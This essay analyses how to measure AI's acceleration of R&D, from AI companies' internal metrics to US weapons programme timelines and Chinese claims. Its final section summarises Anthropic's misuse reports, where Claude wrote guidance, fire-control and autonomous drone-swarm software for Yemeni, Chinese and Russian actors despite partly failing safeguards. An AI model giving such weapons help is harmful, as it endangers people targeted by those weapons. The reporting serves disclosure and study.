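A trial takes people away from their normal work for a few weeks, but an organisation can log its own research for years with little extra effort. The logs rarely include a comparison group, so they are weaker evidence of what caused a change, but they cover real projects, including ones too long for any trial. AI companies have gone furthest in publishing such records, because they want to know how much their models speed up AI research and development (R&D). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. The same is true of weapons laboratories, which could copy some of the companies' records and improve on others.

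### What an organisation can log

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies. Some come from experiments, such as benchmarks and trials, and the rest from surveys, monitoring of daily work, and staff and financial records. The metrics include how researchers divide their time, how many faults turn up in AI-written work, and which actions an AI system may take without a person's approval.

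Most of these metrics measure automation, the share of the work that AI does, rather than acceleration. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could take over most tasks while one remaining human task still limited overall progress. The metrics would then show a lot of automation even though there was little extra progress. If AI later took over that last task, progress could speed up greatly while the metrics barely changed.

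Each metric can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Chan and colleagues suggest tracking computing as a share of R&D spending, which should rise as AI replaces labour, but it also rises when computing gets more expensive or the company wastes it. A new supercomputer for airflow simulations would raise a missile laboratory's share even if the laboratory used no frontier models. AI could reduce the number of researchers, because fewer people can do the same work, or increase it, because people become more valuable while some tasks still need them. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading several metrics together.

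### The share of work that AI leads

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic sets out to measure how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing. For the first measure, Anthropic rated its own work from 0, where AI has no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale of AI involvement, where a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

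The jump from 1 to 26 per cent probably exaggerates how much changed in those six months. An index that counts the work above a threshold can rise quickly when many tasks start just below it. If a model needed new directions every ten minutes in February and every hour in August, a quarter of the work might cross the threshold, even if the people doing it saved only a little more time.

The index also can't be converted into a speed-up factor, because an index of 26 per cent is compatible with many different factors. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work used to take, and AI makes the 26 per cent that it leads five times faster. Another 64 per cent is collaborative and 10 per cent is unchanged. If checking takes up all the time AI saves on the collaborative work, Amdahl's law gives an overall factor of 1.26. If the collaborative work becomes 1.5 times faster, the factor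 is 1.73, and if it becomes twice as fast, the factor is 2.12.

Anthropic's own models produced the ratings from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the models overrated by the same amount in both months, the level would be too high but the rise would still be informative.

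A weapons laboratory may have better records to work from than Slack messages, since engineers formally record design changes, reviews and approvals. Anthropic's scale comes from Epoch AI, which listed more than sixty AI research tasks, based on published literature and brainstorming, and rated how far current AI could automate each one. The laboratory would need its own list, which for missiles would include stress analysis, test planning and failure investigation. Engineers from another programme could rate a random sample of the same records by hand, which would show whether the model's ratings were too high.

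### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use AI agents. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. As late as May, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. But this measures activity, so an hour an agent spends repeating a failed analysis adds as much to the total as an hour spent on a successful one. A weapons laboratory that set a target for agent hours could meet it by running agents for longer, even if they did no more useful work.

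OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and how long those tasks would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once.

This is closer to what a planner needs, because using a model also takes people's time. But an intervention could be a ten-second answer or an afternoon of redirecting the agent. As in Wang's proposal for timing chip-design changes, it would be better to log the minutes an engineer spends before a reviewer accepts the work, along with any faults that appear later.

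In August, Anthropic's safety monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions, but this does not show that Anthropic's agents need far less help than OpenAI's. Anthropic counted automatic blocks per decision, while OpenAI counted tasks, each of which can contain thousands of decisions, and recorded when people helped an agent finish its work.

OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is reasonable for code that either runs or doesn't, but a missile laboratory that did the same would leave out much of its most important work, because nobody can be sure a new fin design works until it has been flight-tested. Its success rate would come mostly from tasks that are easy to check.

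OpenAI's most promising evidence may be that its researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. Nobody set a target for the number of questions, so there was little reason to manipulate it. OpenAI checked whether the questions had moved to another human channel, and as far as it knows they hadn't. A weapons laboratory could track the queue for its stress analysts or guidance specialists. If engineers often wait for those people, a shorter queue could bring the delivery date forward, but the laboratory would have to check that the engineers were getting correct answers elsewhere.

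### Asking the staff

In an internal survey, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and that it made them 50 per cent more productive. If the 60 per cent is a share of their current working time, and 50 per cent more productive means that the same work would otherwise take 1.5 times as long, then the work they did with Claude would have taken about 1.8 times as long without it. METR's estimate for the returning developers in its second trial was much lower, at 1.22 times, though METR thinks that figure is too low.

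METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. An index like Anthropic's has the same weakness if people read it as a measure of speed, since a model that never leads a task can still make an engineer much faster.

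Surveys can also understate the effect. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may stop reporting the time saved on a task once they no longer think of it as part of their job. They may also get used to the tools and expect more of them. A weapons laboratory could reduce both problems by asking engineers about a specific job they finished that week and comparing their answers with the hours they booked to it. Contractors that bill a ministry by the hour already have those records.

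### More output is not always more progress

Output is easy to count, and with AI it has often risen sharply. In a study of 802 developers, He and colleagues (July 2026) found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent.

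Part of the gap may come from work that nobody needed, or from the same work being cut into smaller pieces. Another part probably comes from work waiting for review. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more. Weapons programmes have more reviews than software companies, and most of them are harder to shorten, so unreviewed drawings would probably accumulate even faster than unreviewed code did.

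OpenAI reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. It cautions that its computing capacity also grew over that period, and that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort as other tasks speed up. A laboratory that got a model and a new supercomputer in the same year would also have trouble telling how much each contributed to an increase in simulations.

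Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the overall pace of AI progress, based on fitting two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Anthropic made this judgement even though its models wrote a large majority of its merged code and led a quarter of its R&D. It is a rough judgement about a counterfactual that nobody observed, but it is the best available reason not to infer a high speed-up from a high share of AI work.

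Chan and colleagues suggest a more concrete measure, the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. The equivalent for a missile laboratory would be the engineer-hours and test flights needed to meet a fixed requirement. Both measures have the advantage of holding the result constant, but neither can separate AI's contribution from other improvements, such as better data at the AI company or better range instruments at the laboratory.

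### What a weapons laboratory could record

The table lists some records that a weapons laboratory could keep, most of which it probably has already in some form.

| Record | How it can mislead | How staff could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drawings, analyses and code that a model drafted | The drafts may need heavy correction | Run finished work through a model and label it AI-drafted |
| Engineer-minutes per accepted piece of work | Careless checking looks like efficiency | Approve work without reading it |
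| Simulations run per engineer | More runs may not change any decision | Let an agent launch runs that nobody needs |
| Drawings released | A design that keeps changing needs more drawings | Split one drawing into several |
| Design reviews passed | A model may improve the paperwork and leave the design as it was | Move difficult questions to a later review |
| Failures found before testing | Both better checking and worse designs raise the number | Log trivial faults |
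| Days from change request to accepted change | The slowest changes are still unfinished when somebody calculates the average | Open the request only when the work is nearly done |

Failures found before testing may be the most useful of these, because a failure on the range can delay work by months, but the raw count means little on its own. Suppose engineers used to catch 30 of a missile design's 40 faults on the ground, and the other 10 appeared in flight. With AI, the team makes changes faster, and the design has 80 faults, of which engineers catch 66. They now catch more than twice as many faults, and the share caught has risen from 75 to 82.5 per cent, but 14 faults reach the range instead of 10, so the test campaign will probably take longer. The laboratory should therefore report the faults it missed as well as the ones it caught.

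The last row in the table can show a speed-up that hasn't happened. Suppose half of a laboratory's design changes take two months and the other half take ten, with or without AI. The laboratory gets a model in January and looks at the results at the end of June. Of the changes started since January, only the two-month ones have finished, so the average appears to have fallen from six months to two, a speed-up factor of 3. To avoid this, the laboratory could take every change that began in January, finished or not, and compare the share completed by June with the same share a year earlier.

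Where the saved time goes also matters. After security concerns led OpenAI to restrict work on its Astra models in August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models for one type of training fell by 59.2 per cent in a week. Other models absorbed about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Engineers can move between projects in the same way. If a model frees half of one missile's software team, managers may transfer those people to another missile. The first missile's schedule wouldn't show the benefit, but the laboratory's total output might, so both are worth recording.

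### Building a comparison into the records

A laboratory could get much better evidence from the same records by giving the model to different offices at different times. Suppose office A gets it in January and office B in July. The time A takes to complete a typical design change falls from 50 days in the half-year before January to 35 days in the half-year after, a factor of 1.43. Over the same period B, still without the model, improves from 48 days to 43, a factor of 1.12, which must have come from something else, such as better software or easier work. Dividing 1.43 by 1.12 leaves a speed-up factor of about 1.28 that could be due to the model.

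This assumes that the two offices would otherwise have improved at the same rate. If the most enthusiastic office gets the model first, it may have been improving faster anyway. Drawing lots for the order would deal with that and turn an ordinary rollout into a trial at almost no extra cost. A precise answer would require many offices, though. The laboratory also has to start recording before the first office gets the model, since it can't reconstruct reliable dates afterwards.

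Without a comparison like this, a ministry's announcement that AI has saved time is hard to interpret. Suppose a ministry reports that a model cut the writing of a test plan from three weeks to an hour, which looks like a 120-fold speed-up in working hours. If the three weeks consisted of two working days of writing and 13 of waiting for comments, and somebody now spends half a day checking the model's draft, the plan still takes more than 13 working days, and the speed-up factor is about 1.1. Anyone assessing such a claim should ask whether the ministry measured the old time or relied on people's memories, whether the new time includes checking, and whether the plan passed review at the first attempt.

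### Checking what organisations report

Organisations have reasons to overstate or understate their figures. Chan and colleagues think AI companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention, and might omit weak benchmark results. In weapons work, a contractor paid by the hour has little reason to report that a job now takes fewer hours, while an office seeking money for AI has a strong incentive to find large savings. A ministry might also exaggerate to impress a rival.

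Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and METR has already examined the company's records closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports its highest-level conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for them because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

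METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain how to interpret it. More access would not have resolved that uncertainty. A weapons laboratory would probably do better to agree in advance with an outside evaluator on a few dated records and a comparison group than to open all its files later. The published result could then be just the time from a failed test to an approved fix in offices using the model, as a percentage of the time in offices without it, which would reveal very little about the weapon.

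## Comparing the length of weapons programmes

Records of test plans and design changes can show that parts of a programme got faster. The obvious way to find out whether the whole programme did is to compare how long weapons took to develop before frontier models with how long they take now. The United States publishes enough about its programmes to try this, and Chinese researchers have reported very large time savings from AI. Neither the US data nor the Chinese reports yet show that AI has accelerated a weapons programme. But even a large effect could go undetected for years, because weapons take a long time to develop and many other factors change their schedules.

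### What the 12-year average measures

GAO's average of over 12 years, up from just under 12 in the previous assessment, covers the most expensive US programmes, which now number 75. It averages expected times, using planned dates for weapons that the forces don't have yet. If managers believed AI would save them two years and shortened their plans to match, the average would fall before any weapon was delivered sooner.

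How late a programme is depends on its original schedule as well as on how long the work takes. The Military Times headline *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) confuses the two by describing programmes that take 12 years as 12 years late. If AI made managers' forecasts more realistic, programmes would be late less often without being any faster.

A programme's length also depends on which event counts as its end. GAO uses the date when the forces can first use the weapon, and the services decide what counts as first use. The US Marine Corps declared its first F-35 fighters ready for combat in 2015. According to The Cipher Brief's *Can the Pentagon Buy Faster Before the Next War Arrives?*, the Pentagon finished the last phase of the aircraft's original development programme in March 2024, over a decade later than planned. Using the later date makes the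 programme nearly nine years longer.

Average programme length can change even if nobody works faster or slower, because programmes join and leave the list. Suppose five programmes average 12 years. If an 18-year submarine programme leaves and an 8-year missile programme joins, the average falls to 10. The average also leaves out cancelled weapons, because they have no delivery date. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that the costliest US programmes since 1990 have often failed to deliver anything usable. If an AI model helped a slow programme deliver a weapon that would otherwise have been cancelled, the average could rise.

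Comparing the five years planned for the Pentagon's fast-track programmes with the 12-year average would give a misleading speed-up factor of 2.4. GAO found that the fast-track programmes it reviewed were ending without a weapon that the forces could use, and seven of the eight whose technologies it examined still had immature ones. According to Military Times, Shelby Oakley, who directs this work at GAO, told Defense News that programmes increasingly use the fast-track route to mature technologies, which is "why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster".

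Programmes differ so much in length that a real speed-up would be hard to see. The MQ-25 refuelling drone is 2.5 years late, and construction of one class of destroyer is running up to 55 months behind. Suppose a typical programme takes 12 years and two-thirds of them take between 8 and 18, which means a standard deviation of about 0.4 in the logarithm of the length. GAO looked closely at 38 major programmes in development or early production. If 19 of them used AI and 19 didn't, then by the formula for sizing a trial, the comparison could reliably detect only speed-ups by a factor of about 1.44 or more, enough to cut a 12-year programme to a little over eight years.

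### The T-7A, a fast digital design

Engineers had computer-aided design and simulation for decades before frontier models. A method that could detect a speed-up from AI should also be able to detect one from those tools, but the 12-year average shows no sign of one.

The tools may still have helped. Weapons have become more complicated and contain far more software, so programmes might take 15 years without digital design. Many programmes also use the newer tools only in part. GAO reports that few have a full digital twin, a computer model of a weapon that is kept up to date with data from the real one. The average length of programmes can't show a tool's effect when most of them don't use it, and the same will be true of frontier models until most programmes rely on them.

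The T-7A, a jet trainer that Boeing and Sweden's Saab developed for the US Air Force, is a better test because its makers promoted it as a fast digital design. Boeing says it went from firm concept to first flight in 36 months. The Air Force chose it in September 2018 and expected the first usable group of aircraft in 2024, but by 2023 that date had moved to 2027. The table shows how long the programme looks when measured between different start and end points.

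| What the clock covers | Start | Stop | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's early design | Firm concept, late 2013 | First flight, December 2016 | 3 years |
| The Air Force programme as first planned | Contract, September 2018 | 2024 | 6 years |
| The Air Force programme as replanned in 2023 | Contract, September 2018 | 2027 | 9 years |
| The whole effort, on the 2023 plan | Firm concept, late 2013 | 2027 | 13 years |

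GAO's count starts after the three years of fast work. Boeing built the first two aircraft to compete for the contract, and the Air Force didn't choose a winner until 21 months after the first flight. Designing the aircraft quickly may have helped Boeing win, but it couldn't make the Air Force award the contract earlier.

The three-year delay came later, in turning a prototype into a trainer that the Air Force would accept, and the programme has since had more delays. *Пентагон перенес сроки поставок вооружения для армии США*, an account of the 2026 assessment by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, gives GAO's reasons for the latest ones. The programme needed extra engineering analysis, and the software took longer to finish. Test aircraft were also available less often than planned, because of problems with technical staff and a shortage of spare parts.

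A frontier model might help with the analysis and the software, but it would help much less with the spare parts. One missing part can ground an aircraft even if its software is good. A planner who extrapolated from the trainer's first flight in 2016 would have expected it to be ready years too early, and could make the same mistake with a missile that AI helped to design unusually fast.

Digital design may still have saved time overall on the T-7A. The programme's nine years is shorter than the average, although a trainer is simpler than most of the weapons in that average. Nobody built the same aircraft by older methods, so we can't tell whether the delays would have been worse without the digital model.

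### Tracing the Chinese claims

Much larger speed-ups have been reported in China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that people who think China is winning the AI race often mistake ambitions for achievements, and single examples for the whole picture. The second mistake is especially common in claims about weapons design. In each case below, AI worked on only a small part of the weapon in the headline.

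In the best-known claim, made in 2023, a team at the China Ship Design and Research Center, with military funding, said that its AI had designed the electrical layout of a warship in about a day. Chen reports in *In China, AI warship designer did nearly a year's work in a day* that people with the most advanced computer tools took 300 times as long, and that the team reported 100 per cent accuracy. Asia Times cites a paper in the Chinese journal *Computer Integrated Manufacturing Systems* as the source and gives the human time as 300 days. The AI was a specialised design tool, not a frontier model. It ran on a small computer system, drew on a database of past designs and needed human guidance. Its developers also supplied the comparison with human designers.

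Even if the factor of 300 is right, how much sooner the navy would get its ship depends on what the 300 days were. If they were calendar days in a ten-year programme, and the rest of the ship had to wait for the layout, the programme would finish about ten months sooner, a speed-up factor of 1.09. If they were the combined working days of ten people, the ship would be ready about six weeks sooner at most. If other teams were busy with the hull and engines in the meantime, it might not be ready any sooner.

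The claims about aircraft and hypersonic weapons are harder to convert into estimates of time saved. Chen's *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design* describes a system that trains itself to analyse wind-tunnel experiments. This could help, because the volume of data has grown as Chinese researchers test at Mach 8 and above, but analysing the data is only one step in designing a weapon. Asia Times connects China's J-36 fighter with new software for designing aircraft shapes. Its developers say it can optimise hundreds of variables, including stealth and aerodynamics, without needing more computing as the number grows. This claim is about the computing needed by a mathematical optimisation method, not a language model, and it doesn't cover the time needed to design a fighter.

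Reports in 2025 that Chinese engineers were using DeepSeek's models to design fighters would be more relevant, since those models are general-purpose, but no published study appears to give a timed task or a baseline for that work. The closest documented use is in a Reuters investigation of Chinese tenders and patents, carried by The Jerusalem Post. Beihang University, known for military aviation research, filed a patent that uses DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions against small, slow aircraft. That might make the swarms more effective, but it isn't evidence that anyone designed them faster.

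In 2026 a broader claim spread, that AI had cut the development time of Chinese weapons from years to months. The research behind it covered the design of rolling bearings, according to Observatorio Global's *AI is massively increasing China's new weapon development speed*, which summarises a South China Morning Post article. Engineers at Chongqing University built a system called ChatBearing and published it in *Acta Armamentarii*, a Chinese journal of weapons engineering. ChatBearing cut the time to design a bearing from several hours to under three minutes and reduced the bearings' total weight. The researchers tried it on gearboxes for helicopter tail rotors and wind turbines, and on electric cars.

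ChatBearing combines a large language model with calculation software and thousands of records of existing bearings. The time it saves is small compared with the length of a weapons programme. If a gearbox has 20 bearings and an engineer needs four hours for each, the tool would save one engineer about two weeks. If the loads on the gearbox changed ten times and the engineer had to redo the bearings each time, it would save about 20 weeks, which might matter if the rest of the team had to wait. Many Chinese experiments of this kind also take place outside weapons programmes, because China's classified networks are cut off from the internet and language models are mostly unavailable on them.

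Timelines measured in months can also come from a different kind of project. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of the Chinese military's published requests for AI tools, found that most had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign of experiments and rapid prototyping. A small software contract isn't comparable to a submarine, so dividing the American 12 years by those timelines would wrongly suggest that China was 24 to 48 times faster.

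None of this rules out time savings in China. Experts interviewed by Desmarais (2026) for Euronews think the extent of China's military AI remains unclear, despite its public displays of drones and robots. A ministry that had halved its development times would have good reasons not to publish that.

### What else changes a programme's length

If US programmes that start after 2025 turn out two years shorter than earlier ones, AI would be only one possible explanation, because the Pentagon has changed a lot while frontier models have spread.

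Staff losses at the Pentagon could hide an effect of AI on programme length. MeriTalk's *GAO*, a summary of the 2026 assessment, reports that the Pentagon approved more than 48,000 employees, 6.3 per cent of its workforce, for a resignation scheme in the first half of 2025. Of 48 programmes, 40 reported workforce problems, and some reported losing institutional knowledge. If the losses made programmes 10 per cent longer and AI made them 10 per cent shorter, the two effects would almost cancel, and AI would appear to have had no effect in a before-and-after comparison.

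Changes to the rules could have the opposite effect. GAO recommended that fast-track programmes begin with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. If it follows through, years of difficult work will take place before the official start, and the programmes will look faster even if the weapons arrive on the same day. Budgets affect the start date too. In a June 2026 report quoted by The Cipher Brief, GAO criticised the budget process for rewarding "starting fast", meaning that officials award large contracts early to avoid losing the money to another programme. A contract signed two years before the design is ready adds two years to the programme's length.

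Managers who are short of time also change their goals. The Air Force cut the test flights of its hypersonic cruise missile from seven to five, and the programme still has almost no spare time in its schedule, according to UNIAN. An evaluator who compared only dates would count the two dropped flights as time saved. The new presidential aircraft programme is changing its test plan so that the Air Force can take over certification work from the civil aviation regulator. By October, the Air Force had approved only seven of about 80 certification plans. If approvals of the rest speed up, an evaluator would have to work out whether a model had improved the paperwork or the new reviewers worked differently.

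War can shorten a weapons programme more than any tool has. In early 1991 the US Air Force dropped a new bunker-busting bomb on Iraq within weeks of an urgent request for one, partly because the engineers made the casings from old gun barrels. They had no AI, but the war gave them a narrow requirement and permission to skip most of the usual steps. Frontier models have spread during wars in Ukraine and Iran that have made the White House and Congress impatient with slow procurement. A state that adopts AI because it is desperate for weapons will probably also shorten its programmes by skipping steps.

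The last difficulty is that an average US programme starting in 2026 won't deliver its first weapons until about 2038, when nobody will be using the models its engineers started with. Planners won't learn much about AI in design from programmes that finish sooner. The design of a missile due in 2028 may have been settled before good models existed, in which case AI could only have helped with the end of the work. Among programmes that start after 2025, the first to finish will also be the quickest, so an early average would exaggerate the speed-up, as an average of finished design changes does.

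### A better comparison

Evaluators could avoid most of the wait by timing stages instead of whole programmes. Programme records already give the dates of the contract, the approval of the detailed design, the first flight and the end of testing. A design stage that starts in 2026 might give a result by 2029. As the T-7A shows, evaluators should still follow the programme through testing, and add any extra time engineers spend correcting the design to the stage where the fault arose.

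They could also match each programme that uses AI with a similar one that doesn't. Paired programmes should develop the same kind of weapon, have a similar starting maturity and budget, and begin within a year or two of each other so that staff cuts and reforms affect both. Matching makes the comparison more precise. With the same standard deviation of 0.4, detecting a speed-up factor of 1.2 would take about 76 programmes in each group without matching. If the lengths of paired programmes had a correlation of 0.6, about 30 pairs would be enough.

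Thirty pairs is still more than the US could form from the 38 programmes that GAO examined closely, so a ministry would need to include its allies' programmes or settle for detecting only larger effects. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody recorded. If the most capable managers adopt AI first, their programmes would probably have finished sooner anyway. Successive versions of one weapon, such as the four planned for the PrSM missile, are poor matches because the later versions build on the earlier ones and should take less time even without AI.

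Evaluators could deal better with the problem of capable managers by drawing lots to decide which design offices get the model first, as a laboratory could do when timing design changes. The offices would time larger pieces of work than a laboratory would, such as the complete design of a fin or a seeker. A contractor with twelve offices that each finish four such designs a year would have 96 to compare after two years, but probably no finished missiles. Here too, the evaluators should follow each design through testing.

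Another measure is the number of new prototypes that reach testing each year. It gives a result every year, and for a rival's missiles it may be the only measure available, because other governments can often detect the flights. Analysts should count distinct designs rather than flights, because otherwise a laboratory that cut its test flights from seven to five would look slower even if it had learned enough from five.

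A rise in the number of prototypes could come from a larger budget as easily as from AI. If a rival goes from flying three new missile designs a year to six, a planner has to respond whatever the cause. But to find out whether AI was responsible, an analyst would want to compare the rival with a state that has similar money and skills but no frontier models. This gets harder every year because anyone can download a capable open-weight model, and soon there may be no such state left.

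## Weapons developers observed using AI models

Some weapons developers use commercial AI models over the internet, and the companies that run the models can read their conversations. These conversations come from real projects, so they show which tasks developers choose to give a model. But each company sees only its own customers, and only the part of their work that they bring to its models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of them involved conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of the six, people used Claude to build weapons software.

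### Four weapons projects

The Yemeni group had the most ambitious plans. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. Anthropic says the group used Claude in place of human engineers to write its guidance, navigation and control software. Several copies of the model worked at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards stopped many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired the guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed, because its members asked Claude within hours what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon.

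Anthropic says the group is in northern Yemen but does not name it. The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, control that territory, and both The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* and CNN suggest the company means them. That is a reasonable guess, but it relies mostly on geography. Anthropic does not say who paid for the work or gave the orders.

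One user in China was working on a system for intercepting torpedoes. Claude drafted a specification for the software that aims and times the interceptor, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and a briefing on competing US systems. It also wrote parts of the software and a plan for testing them. The user claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry. Anthropic thinks the user was working with a Chinese defence manufacturer that wanted to sell the system to the Chinese navy, but could not identify the person or the company. Anthropic describes documents and pieces of software, but no hardware.

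The Russian drone team wanted to build a swarm of explosive drones that could choose their own targets, including people, and detonate without a human's approval. Claude wrote and tested much of the code, and the team ran it in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. Anthropic doesn't report that any drone flew. It judged the team to be freelancers who did both civilian and military work, not a Russian state body. Eight of the team's nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance jobs. The team had ties to a regional university. Anthropic could not verify the team's claim that the Russian defence ministry funded it.

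The other Chinese developer has the clearest link to a state. This user built 12 versions of software for planning attacks on air defences, with about 16 modules. The software estimates what an opponent's radars can detect, how well jamming would work, and which sites to attack first. Partway through development, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. Account data and conversation content pointed to Chinese research institutions, including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences, and Anthropic believes the user was a defence researcher. This evidence doesn't establish that the academy ordered the software or that anyone in the armed forces has used it.

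### Buying, spying and stealing

The remaining two weapons cases involved procurement and information gathering, not engineering. In Russia, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and write tender documents for goods with civilian and military uses, such as German magnetic sensors. In China, a user who claimed to lead a team of three gathered public information on foreign microwave weapons and their parts suppliers, and had Claude write briefings that Anthropic thinks were for senior Communist Party, military or security officials. Work like this can affect a programme's schedule. Missing spare parts helped to delay the T-7A trainer, and using a model to find a supplier two months sooner could save more time than using one to write code.

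Another of Anthropic's cases, which the company treats as a cyberattack, may also have saved somebody development time. Hackers whose methods match those of Russian state espionage used AI at every stage of a campaign against mostly Ukrainian and European targets, including drone manufacturers. They stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. A developer might gain more from a rival's working code than from any code a model could write. The benchmarks and experiments with engineers would not detect a speed-up from theft.

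### How Anthropic judged uplift

Anthropic judges uplift by how far AI improves the speed, scale and depth of an actor's work. It marked the stages where the Yemeni group and the Russian drone team had each used Claude on a diagram called the systems engineering V. The left arm runs down from requirements to detailed design and code, and the right arm runs up through integration and testing to the finished system. Anthropic also rated the Russian team's systems by technology readiness level (TRL).

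The V shows how much of a project the model was involved in. This is useful because the published engineering benchmarks leave out requirements, testing and certification. These developers gave Claude all three kinds of work. The torpedo user had it write a specification, compliance documents and a test plan, and the Yemeni group asked it to explain a failed flight. Benchmark designers therefore have good reason to add such tasks.

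A TRL, by contrast, records how far a project has got but not how fast it got there. The Russian team started in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had shut it down by the end of August, so it went from nothing to code on real boards in at most three and a half months. If the team would have needed a year without Claude, the speed-up factor was at least 3.4. If free drone software already provided much of what the team needed, and it would have taken four months without Claude, the factor could have been as low as 1.1. The TRL would be the same in both cases.

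Anthropic's ratings also depend on what developers chose to discuss with Claude. The company says it had limited visibility into the Yemeni programme as a whole. The group could have been further ahead or further behind on engines or airframes than its conversations suggested.

Anthropic comes closest to claiming a speed-up in the torpedo case. It says the user shortened the development time for certification records, compliance documents and the fire control software, and sped up review by having Claude play a hostile expert who criticised each draft of the proposal. Anthropic gives no figure for how long any of this took or how long it would have taken without Claude.

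Faster drafting alone would save the programme little time, because approval, certification and testing would still remain. Rehearsing the reviewers' criticism could save more. If a real round of review takes three months and the rehearsal makes two rounds unnecessary, the programme finishes six months sooner. Whether the rehearsal saved any time depends on the real reviewers, and Anthropic doesn't report that any of them read the proposal.

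The table sets out what Anthropic reports about time in each project, and what else an evaluator would need to calculate a speed-up factor.

| Project | What Anthropic reports about time | What else an evaluator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Yemeni rocket | The group asked Claude about the failed test within hours | How long the repair took, and how long earlier repairs took without a model |
| Torpedo defence | The user compressed the timelines for documents and software | Times with and without Claude, and the manufacturer's decision |
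| Russian drone swarm | Work started in mid-May 2026 | The date the code first ran on a board, and how long a similar team takes without a model |
| Air defence attack planning | The user made 12 versions | The date of each version, and a test of whether the later ones were better |

Unlike the rest, the planning software is itself the finished product. It needs no airframe or test range, so faster coding could shorten most of the project. Someone would still have to check its radar calculations against real radars, which is difficult when the radars belong to an opponent.

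Anthropic judged uplift more openly in its biology cases. It estimated that one researcher got limited, mostly clerical help from two of its weaker models, based on a close reading of the conversations and on what those models can do. This is better than relying on the user's opinion, but it doesn't compare the researcher's pace with and without Claude. In another biology case, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. Combined with the time the draft would have taken without the model, that figure would give a speed-up factor for the application, but not for the laboratory work it proposed.

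### The Houthis and outside analysts respond

Hazam al-Assad, a member of the Houthis' political bureau, told AP it was "unreasonable and illogical" to think that the movement would rely on open sources to develop weapons. He said its forces already had their own modern production capabilities and technology. A government or armed group would probably deny needing such help whether or not its engineers used Claude.

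Trevor Ball, a weapons analyst at Armament Research Services, was sceptical for a different reason. He told AP that the Houthis might be asking Claude about hypersonic missiles but have nowhere near the production or technical capabilities to build them. His comment supports the view that the limit is factories and materials, which a model can't supply, but it concerns the hardest of the group's three projects. The guided rocket used cheap commercial electronics, and the group had already built and fired one, so production was not the reason that test did not succeed.

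Ball also pointed out that the Houthis already have Iranian anti-ship missiles that can adjust their course in flight. He thinks they are probably trying to depend less on Iranian shipments. If he is right, comparing Claude's help with having no guidance software would exaggerate its effect, because the alternative was software from Iran. The model's main benefit would be that the Houthis no longer depended on Iran as a supplier, and they might accept a slower or worse missile to achieve that.

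Adam Baron, who studies Yemen at the New America think tank, warned AP's readers against underestimating the Houthis. He said they are getting better as an institution at using technology, including by drawing on Iranian expertise and Claude. Both analysts could be right, since an organisation can be good at adopting new tools and still be unable to make a hypersonic missile.

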